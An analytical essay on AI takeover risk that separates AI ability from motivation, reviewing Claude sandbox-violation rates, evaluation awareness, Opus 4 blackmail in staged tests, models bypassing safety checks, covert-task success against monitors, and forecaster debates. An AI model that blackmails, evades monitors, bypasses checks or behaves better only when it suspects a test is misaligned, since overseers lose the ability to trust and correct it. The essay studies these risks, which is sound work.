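Successive versions of Claude seem to be getting better behaved. Claude Mythos and Claude Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved organisations. Anthropic tested whether models would use credentials or files that were off limits in a test environment whose protections it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results:

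| Model | Scenarios in which it used something off limits |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Because the environment's protections were weak, the test mostly measures propensity. The later model was more capable but misbehaved less, the opposite of what one would expect if ability by itself made motives worse. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

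On the hopeful reading, training has made the model less willing to break rules, and it has separately become better at noticing artificial situations. On the other reading, the model breaks fewer rules *because* it notices them. A single overall rate can't tell these apart. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of runs, a number chosen only for illustration:

| Violations when it suspects a test | Violations when it doesn't | Overall rate |
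|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 0% | 31% | 3.1% |
| 3.4% | 0% | 3.1% |

The case in the second row would be alarming, because the model would misbehave nearly as much in real use as Mythos 5 did in the test. The case in the third row is also possible, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may see no harm in breaking a rule.

Anthropic's earlier results give some reason to worry about the second row. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. Reward-seeking would produce the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues warn that if a model behaves well because it thinks a grader is looking for good behaviour, further training may only improve its beliefs about what graders reward.

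However, suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 39% if Opus 5.5 is among the models that voiced it less often, because Opus 5.5 reached almost the same low rate. Models may also have suspicions they don't voice, which weakens this argument. The most likely explanation seems to be a real improvement, though its size is uncertain. Anthropic itself rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low.

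Testers could narrow the uncertainty by making scenarios more realistic, or by comparing runs that differ only in how artificial they look. Records of ordinary use are better still, because they show what a model does outside a staged test. But ordinary use offers few opportunities for serious wrongdoing, and people have to notice when a model takes one.

### Behaviour with a real chance of success

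None of these models has had a realistic chance of taking over the world, so even a hostile one would have had no reason to try. The absence of takeover attempts so far therefore provides almost no evidence about the models' motives, as Karnofsky's point about quiet periods implies.

Small violations are more informative about a model's inhibitions, because the model often has a good chance of getting away with them. If a model regularly deceives people to finish a programming task, an aversion to deceiving people won't stop it from doing something worse. A model that never deceives anyone over small things is more reassuring, but even a strong reason to be honest when little is at stake might be outweighed when everything is.

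Researchers can stage a larger opportunity, as *Agentic Misalignment* did on the scale of one company. They could also raise the apparent odds of success in steps and see whether misbehaviour rises with them. An increase would be a serious warning, but a finding of no increase would hold only for the odds that the model believed. A staged chance to take over the world would have to convince a system capable of actually doing it, and such a system would be unusually hard to fool.

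## How the emphasis has moved between ability and motivation since 2008

For most of the debate about AI takeover, writers had no capable systems to test. They put most of their effort into whichever premise their readers found harder to believe, and in 2008 that was usually the premise that AI could overpower humanity.

### Whether one system could pull ahead

Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* covered both ability and motivation. It warned against inferring motivation from ability, a mistake he called the *giant cheesecake fallacy*. A superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, but the future won't be full of them unless it also wants to build them. People made the same mistake when they inferred that AI would wipe out humanity, or cure every disease, because it could.

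His case that AI could overpower humanity relied heavily on speed. He compared a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, where each fission set off 1.0006 others on average. If each improvement to an AI led to 1.0006 further improvements, the process would grow about 400-fold in 10,000 rounds. If each led to only 0.9994, it would shrink to about a four-hundredth of its original size. A very small change in this number might therefore separate slow progress from explosive growth.

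In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could outrun the rest of the world. Hanson agreed that AI could make growth much faster, but expected the whole economy to speed up together, because firms trade and copy one another's ideas. Yudkowsky thought one project might pull ahead largely by itself.

Speed mattered so much because the faster AI improves, the larger the gap in ability that a given head start produces. Suppose one project is six months ahead and everyone's AI improves at the same rate. The leader would be about 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival if ability doubled every two years, but about 67 million times as capable if it doubled every week. Hanson's reply was, in effect, that nobody could keep such a lead to themselves.

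The debate was mainly about ability, but the answer also affected how much any one system's motives mattered. If one AI could surpass everyone else, the future would depend on that AI's goals, whereas if many AIs competed, law and trade might restrain the ones with bad goals.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) kept this order. It has chapters on how fast AI might improve, whether the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage and what it could do with one, and only then a chapter on what it would want. He summarised the first of these in a formula:

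rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress could jump once the AI supplied most of the effort. Bostrom expected the leading project to have no rival at the same stage if the rise to superintelligence took days or less, but probably several if it took decades.

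The idea of a decisive strategic advantage also made the motivation premise easier to defend. As Carlsmith points out, an AI that could take over very easily needs only a slight preference for doing so.

### The 2019 claims of a shift

In 2019 three researchers, Tom Adamczewski, Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo, pointed out that the arguments for AI risk had changed. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found that *Superintelligence* treats alignment as the main problem and assumes a sudden jump in ability. According to Adamczewski, that assumption supports the claims that one system could gain a decisive advantage and that people couldn't solve alignment by trial and error. Later writers such as Christiano and Grace dropped the assumption of a jump but still worried about misaligned AI. Others had moved to misuse or war between great powers, which don't require an AI with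 bad motives.

In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Ngo counted at least six distinct arguments and said a person could believe any one of them without the others. He considered three explanations for the shift in arguments, one of which was that only the emphasis had changed. He thought the other two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, and doubted that any single explanation was mainly responsible.

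Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the classic arguments in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He objected to the picture of a "brain in a box", a single powerful system that appears in a world without anything similar. He argued that if progress is smooth, people will meet weaker versions of the same problems first. He also doubted that developers give an AI its abilities and its goals separately. For example, they can't make a robot good at cleaning houses without teaching it something about what people count as a clean house.

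Carlsmith acknowledged this discussion in his 2021 report but held that the core worry had stayed the same. The worry is that intelligent agents are a powerful force, so building ones far more intelligent than people is dangerous, particularly if they might want power.

The texts support Carlsmith about the worry itself, since Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Carlsmith all feared capable agents that would take power as a means to some other goal. But they support Adamczewski about the reasoning. Much of the earlier case for ability, and indirectly some of the case for motivation, relied on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Carlsmith's report reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument that doesn't require such a jump. It sets a low bar for ability at the start and argues separately, near the end, that power-seeking systems could overcome human resistance.

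Carlsmith's later work is the best evidence for Adamczewski's view. In the 2025 essay, he says that without an easy takeover, it becomes harder to get from "power would be useful" to "the AI will try". He adds that the classic reasoning can still work with many systems, if they could easily coordinate or if each could easily go rogue. So writers who gave up the sudden jump had to either argue for some other kind of easy takeover or say much more about what AI would want.

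### Limits set by capability

AI companies focused first on ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy required stronger safeguards if a model became able to do certain harmful things. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in draft that December, rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated above medium after safeguards.

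Rules like these suited companies whose staff disagreed about AI's motives, because staff could agree on precautions without resolving that disagreement. The rules also covered misuse, where the harmful motive is a person's rather than the AI's.

In 2024, researchers began to set out how a developer might justify releasing a more dangerous model. They borrowed the *safety case* from industries such as nuclear power, where it means a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, described four kinds of argument:

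- **Inability:** the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge it safe.

The simplest argument for a model's safety is that it can't cause a given harm. A developer lists the ways a model could cause the harm, finds an easier task that any model capable of the harm could do, and shows that the model fails at it even when testers try hard to help it succeed. The developer must also rule out deliberate failure, so motives still matter somewhat, but the argument doesn't assume that the model has good intentions.

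Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks an ability also stop working as models improve. Once a model passes a test that is easier than the dangerous task, the test can no longer show that the model is safe, though passing doesn't show that it is dangerous either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an example from February 2026, when Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

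By November the same kind of argument was harder to defend. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had still not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) disputed this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and possibly threefold. A developer whose model is this close to the threshold needs some other reason to think it is safe.

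### From inability to propensity

Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its own models show the change. The ratings in the table are Anthropic's own.

| Report | Main claims about ability | Main claims about motivation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | It is unreliable at complex tasks | It probably has no dangerous goals | Very low |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | It can't undermine the tests of its alignment | Earlier models, its training and its test results give little sign of dangerous goals | Very low |
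| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It can't deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence | It has no dangerous, coherent goals | Very low, but higher than before |
| Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, August 2026 | It is unlikely to be good at evading oversight | Severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely | Low |

Anthropic (2025) began with the claim that Opus 4 was too unreliable. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 begins with two claims that are mainly about motivation. Anthropic wrote that report partly to avoid relying on judgments about capability thresholds, which it considered difficult and subjective.

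The claims about ability have also become narrower. Anthropic once relied on a model being too unreliable to carry out complex sabotage, but now relies much more on the model being unable to hide bad motives from people looking for them. This matters in the April report because Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview willing to misbehave to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases, earlier versions actively covering up what they did. It concluded that neither behaviour meant a significantly higher risk of serious harm.

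### The argument for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic presented the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 as a change from its previous assessment, so most of the argument is in its August *Risk Report* (2026). That report concerns models with extensive access inside an organisation, which they might use to sabotage safety research, plant flaws in code, corrupt the training of later models, escape, or interfere with governments. Any of these could make a takeover easier, though none is a takeover by itself.

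The report makes eight claims. *Pervasive* misalignment shows up in a wide range of situations, while *context-dependent* misalignment appears only in particular ones.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Ability to evade oversight |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Mostly motivation |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Motivation |
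| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Mostly motivation, some ability |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Ability, measured against defences |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Ability, measured against defences |
| 7. The report considers enough routes to harm | Neither one alone |
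| 8. The risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low | Mostly the motives and abilities of the people or AIs who might do it |

For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic roughly multiplies the chance that it exists, the harm it would tend to cause, and the chance that the safeguards fail. For known misalignment, the first of these is high because Anthropic has already seen it, so the case depends on the other two.

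Some evidence about the harm factor comes from ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the model released before 5.2, reports that the model worked around safety checks, or started helper agents with those checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that monitors examined. Anthropic judged that the model's motive was to finish users' tasks, not to pursue a goal of its own.

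Motivation matters most for pervasive misalignment, in which a model has bad motives in nearly every situation. Anthropic is only somewhat confident that it could stop such a model, so it relies mainly on the claim that none exists.

Anthropic hasn't caught its models in severe misalignment, but this is reassuring only if it would have caught them. The argument about motives therefore still depends on the claim that models lack the covert capabilities to avoid detection. If that claim is wrong, several of the other claims are weaker too.

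Anthropic tests covert ability by having a model attempt a hidden task while another model monitors it. On the LinuxArena test, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had also improved its monitor. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Mythos Preview had succeeded undetected in 15% of attempts against the old monitor, with or without extended reasoning. Anthropic concluded that the claim about covert capabilities was not significantly weaker than before.

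That seems reasonable for a single release, since the relevant comparison is between a model and the monitors watching it. But comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large change over several releases. If the undetected rate rose from 15% to 22%, and then rose by the same proportion three more times, it would reach nearly 70%.

Anthropic also gives four reasons for thinking pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments in deliberately producing misaligned ones, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Each reason alone supports at most "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could support "very unlikely" if they were fully independent, but at least two depend on the same assumption, that Anthropic would notice bad behaviour.

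The argument from earlier models revives part of the 2008 debate. It works only if a new model's motives resemble those of its predecessors, and Anthropic lists a sudden change in capabilities or propensities as one of its limitations. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz (2026) also objects that Opus 4.6's good record is little evidence of what a stronger model would do, because he thinks Opus 4.6 wouldn't have tried anything serious, knowing it would fail. Anthropic acknowledged that the argument from earlier models was weaker for Mythos Preview.

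Anthropic doesn't treat its argument as conclusive either. In August it raised its overall risk rating from very low to low because of incidents during cybersecurity tests, even though it thought the argument probably supported a lower rating. It kept the rating at low for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed.

### What the move costs

If a model can't cause a catastrophe, people don't have to trust its aims, but they do when its developer argues that it could cause one but wouldn't. Control arguments depend less on that trust, because testers can assume that the model is hostile and check whether the safeguards still hold. But Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards in the case where the model's motives would be worst.

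Evidence about propensity can also stop applying more easily than evidence about ability. Someone who steals a trustworthy model might retrain it to behave differently, whereas a model that lacks a dangerous skill would first have to learn it. New models also have short track records. Anthropic rated its alignment evidence as somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5 because staff had used the newer model less.

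Tests of propensity become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of being tested seemed to influence a choice in 43% of the transcripts from an audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic estimated this by examining the model's internal workings as well as what it wrote. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

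Claims about propensity are also harder for outsiders to check than claims about ability. Outsiders can test for many dangerous abilities if a developer gives them access to the model, but to judge its motives they may also need training records, internal monitoring and details of past incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, assessed the August argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither. Anthropic has announced broader access for independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

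## Why optimists and pessimists argue past each other

In one online forum, a commenter asked why an AI indifferent to human wellbeing would decide to kill everyone. Someone pointed the commenter to Karnofsky's essay on whether AI could defeat all of us combined. The commenter objected that these are "two very different questions," because Karnofsky assumes malice from the start and so explains how hostile AI systems could beat humanity but not why indifferent ones would want to.

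The reply was better than it looks. The other person thought the question assumed that AI would need human society, whereas Karnofsky had argued convincingly that AI systems could build their own. This removes a reason for restraint, but an AI that didn't need people would still need a reason to get rid of them.

Other writers have taken up the question the commenter actually asked. *But why would the AI kill us?* is about an AI that is truly indifferent to us. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that if AI systems held effectively all power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But it adds that the systems might care about people slightly, or someone else might reward them for sparing us. The argument explains why indifference could be deadly once AI is in charge, but it doesn't explain why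 an indifferent AI would take charge.

Sometimes an argument about motives gets a reply about ability. The paperclip argument is about motives, since it applies instrumental convergence to an AI that wants only paperclips. The writer Richard Hanania responded that intelligence has diminishing returns, so a much smarter AI might not be much more powerful. He could be right about that even if the paperclip argument is sound. Commenters objected that he imagined the AI working its way up through ordinary politics, when it could just kill people or threaten to. Both sides were now discussing ability, but Hanania meant the ability to rule, while his commenters meant the ability to destroy.

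People who agree that AI is dangerous also disagree about how capable it is or could become. *Some thoughts on messaging around alignment with respect to advanced AI systems* describes misaligned AI as something that could threaten humanity's existence, but calls the arguments that it would quickly gain a decisive strategic advantage unconvincing. In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* (2026), Haggstrom describes a split between critics who think AI is dangerous because it is too stupid and those, like himself, who think it is becoming too smart. Both groups want far-reaching regulation, but he has come to doubt that they can work together.

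### Each side's favourite argument

*Why They Disagree* suggests that this pattern is common. It used language models to extract arguments about AI from Lex Fridman Podcast interviews released between 2018 and 2026, and found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic.

The pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans, while the optimists most often argued that nobody has a credible near-term path to superintelligence. The pessimists were mainly talking about motivation and the optimists about ability. Both could be right, because a superintelligence might be deadly even if nobody is close to building one.

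The models compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers and classified 82% of the pairs as incompatible. They attributed about 40% of the underlying disagreements to beliefs about cause and effect, 26% to forecasts, and only 11% to values. This is fairly encouraging, because evidence can change people's minds about causes and forecasts. But the study covers only what guests chose to argue in interviews, so a guest who talked only about motives may also have had firm views about ability.

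### Debaters who understood each other

If people disagreed only because they confused the two premises, careful study of each other's arguments should bring their views closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for it in April and May 2023. The study also appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

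Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI. They debated on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

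| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

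In these forecasts, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not have counted, so the forecasts don't measure how likely the participants thought a takeover was. One concerned participant lowered their forecast partly because they had come to expect a takeover instead of a catastrophe.

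The debate itself seems to have changed few minds. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the public and political response to AI risk, which had grown after GPT-4's release. Other adversarial collaborations have also had mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participating scholars said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

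The participants understood one another well enough that each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. The sceptics' list of their own arguments covered both premises. It included the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares made the same argument against Carlsmith's multiplied probabilities.

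### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their forecasts. A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 15.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible forecasts average out to her present one:

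0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

Under this rule, a sceptic whose estimate is now 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that the evidence will raise it to 1%.

The table gives each group's median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100, depending on what happens by 2030. The second column relates each question to the two premises.

| Event by 2030 | Bears on | Concerned, if yes / if no | Sceptics, if yes / if no |
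|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | Ability | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Ability | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | Motivation | 30% / 18% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | Motivation | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
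| AI deliberately swings a democratic election by itself | Both | 20% / 21% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | Neither | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Neither directly | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Neither directly | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |

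Solving alignment would almost end the concerned group's worry, but it would make no difference to the median sceptic, who already considered catastrophe very unlikely. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, such as an AI swinging an election. So years of research on the questions that matter most to one group could fail to bring the other any closer to agreement.

The evaluators' question about copying and shutdown was one of the most useful for bringing the groups closer together. A "yes" would give the sceptics a real example of a danger they had heard about only in theory, while a "no" would mean that years of progress had passed without it appearing. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5.

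For each group, the most informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. This can be a reasonable way to judge evidence, because if a careful person who shares your outlook becomes much more worried, they have probably learned something.

General progress in AI had surprisingly little effect on participants' risk forecasts. The median concerned participant gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 20%. AI has since proved major open conjectures. But the concerned group had said that its risk forecast would stay at 20% if AI solved such problems and be about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' forecast would barely move from 0.1%. Participants might answer differently now, but their answers give some reason to doubt that impressive new models will settle the argument.

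Rosenberg and colleagues identify four longer-term sources of disagreement:

- how soon AI will far exceed humans in every relevant area;
- how often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult;
- how well society will respond.

AI's goals are a matter of motivation, while the timing of superhuman AI and the difficulty of killing everyone are matters of ability. Society's response affects both, since governments can strengthen defences and require more careful training. The sceptics were therefore more doubtful than the concerned group about several things at once, rather than accepting one premise and rejecting the other. Small differences on each question can multiply into a large disagreement overall.

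### Who is supposed to be acting

People may also misunderstand each other because they have different actors in mind. The Federation of American Scientists divides the debate into three camps in its May 2026 report, which draws on meetings it held with the Future of Life Institute. The table shows who each camp thinks is acting, according to the report, and the last column follows from that account.

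| Camp | Who acts | Whose motives matter |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage: AI is overhyped | People and institutions | Those of the people selling, funding and deploying AI |
| Normal technology: AI will change society gradually | People and organisations working with AI | Those of the users |
| Autonomous power: AI may become far more capable than humans | Increasingly, AI itself | Those of the AI as well |

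Suppose someone in the autonomous power camp asks what a very capable AI would want. Someone in the mirage camp may reply that companies exaggerate AI's powers to attract investment. That could be true, but it is about the companies' motives rather than the AI's. The second person thinks the question hardly makes sense because software doesn't want anything. Evidence that a model blackmailed someone in a test won't persuade them either if they see the blackmail as a story researchers got a text generator to write.

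The federation acknowledges that the camps overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose work gave the normal technology camp its name, take deception by AI models seriously as an engineering problem. The federation also finds that the camps use different analogies. People who compare AI to cryptocurrency expect disappointment, those who compare it to electricity expect decades of adjustment, and those who compare it to a new species expect a struggle for control. None of these analogies can establish what AI will be able to do or what it will want.

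### A review that keeps the questions apart

Some critics do answer each argument on its own terms. Kraus (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the website Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He thinks the book fails to settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. The first question concerns motivation, the second concerns ability, and the third could affect both.

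Kraus answers the book's evolutionary argument about motives by saying that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes. On ability, he says that intelligence isn't the same as power and that each obstacle in the book's takeover story is a place where people could improve their defences. If laboratories had better security, for example, the story's AI might not be able to start its pandemic.

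But even Kraus doesn't keep the two questions entirely separate. He suggests that billions of capable AI agents might help people resist a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with each other, because nobody will know how to keep them loyal to humans. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they think, and needn't be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. As in Karnofsky's essay, the argument about whether AI could win now depends on what goals the other AI systems will have.

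Kraus's third question has already been partly tested. In the book's story, the AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but its developers do no real safety testing. Kraus found that combination implausible. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and by then the leading developers were testing their models extensively. That supports Kraus, although developers can still be slow to notice problems, as in the two-month delay over the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

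### Disagreements that remain

Separating the premises almost completely resolves the forum exchange, because the commenter wanted an argument about motives and such arguments exist. Separating them also shows that Hanania's point about intelligence can't refute the paperclip argument, though it might make the argument less urgent. But other disagreements remain even when everyone knows which premise they are discussing.

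Much of the dispute may be about when AI becomes dangerous. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over 1,000 years at 30%, and the concerned group gave a similar figure. The concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100. If the sceptics had spread theirs evenly over the 1,000 years, only about 2% would have fallen before then. The two groups agree less than these figures suggest, because the 1,000-year question also covered less extreme outcomes, such as very low human wellbeing.

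The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group was more willing to rely on them. Splitting the argument into ability and motivation doesn't help someone who thinks both halves are speculation. The split is more useful for ability, because researchers can safely demonstrate some of the relevant skills, whereas a convincing demonstration of motivation might be the takeover itself.

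**Starting assumptions.** According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, sceptics tend to expect gradual change and consider the world resilient, while concerned experts expect more abrupt shifts. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group often started from a different precedent, the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. People who start from the slow pace of history want a strong argument that AI will be different, while those who start from the extinctions want a strong argument that we will be safe.

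**The burden of proof.** One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the concerned group needs long arguments because it is predicting a break with history, while sceptics can point out that nothing like this has happened before. Another agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a very bad sign. That is a fair reason to lower one's estimate of the risk but a weaker reason to do nothing, as some sceptics said themselves. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

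**Confidence.** Two people can accept both premises and still argue because one is nearly certain and the other isn't. In another online exchange, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book thought the chance of takeover was high, perhaps between 1% and 40%, and wanted many partial measures to reduce it. A defender of the book had taken the critic's short review to mean that the current situation was basically good. They were closer on the danger than they seemed from the review or the reply, but they disagreed about whether anything short of a global halt would help.

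### Questions that locate a disagreement

Conditional questions can show where two people part ways, because each one holds something fixed:

1. What outcome are you predicting, and by when?
2. If AI systems tried to take over by then, and people and other AI systems resisted, how likely would they be to succeed?
3. If success were certain, how likely is it that some system would try?
4. If the odds were only even, how likely would an attempt be?
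5. What could you see beforehand that would change your answers?
6. If that evidence doesn't arrive in time, what should people do?

People who answer question 2 differently disagree about an AI's ability, and people who answer question 3 differently disagree about its motivation. If they agree on question 3 but not question 4, they disagree about how much the risk of failure would deter an AI. If they agree on everything up to question 5 and still want different policies, they probably disagree about the burden of proof.

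*Why They Disagree* compares podcast interviews with LeCun, the optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled in the long term. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by hostile AI, as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs for a century, and that with superintelligence a single failure could be final.

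On question 1, LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun predicts that people can manage the risk, while Yampolskiy predicts that nobody can guarantee safety forever. Both could be right, because a risk that seems manageable in any one year can still add up over a century.

They clearly disagree on question 2. LeCun thinks good AI systems could contain a bad one, while Yampolskiy thinks people would get no second chance. *Why They Disagree* traces most of their differences to whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

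Question 3 is useful because neither man's argument here answers it. Yampolskiy's comparison with software bugs shows at most that something will eventually go wrong, not that the faulty system would seek power. LeCun argues elsewhere that AI won't have a drive to dominate, but his defence against hostile AI also depends on the assistants staying loyal once they are at least as clever as the attackers. If Yampolskiy challenged that assumption, the two would be arguing about the same premise.
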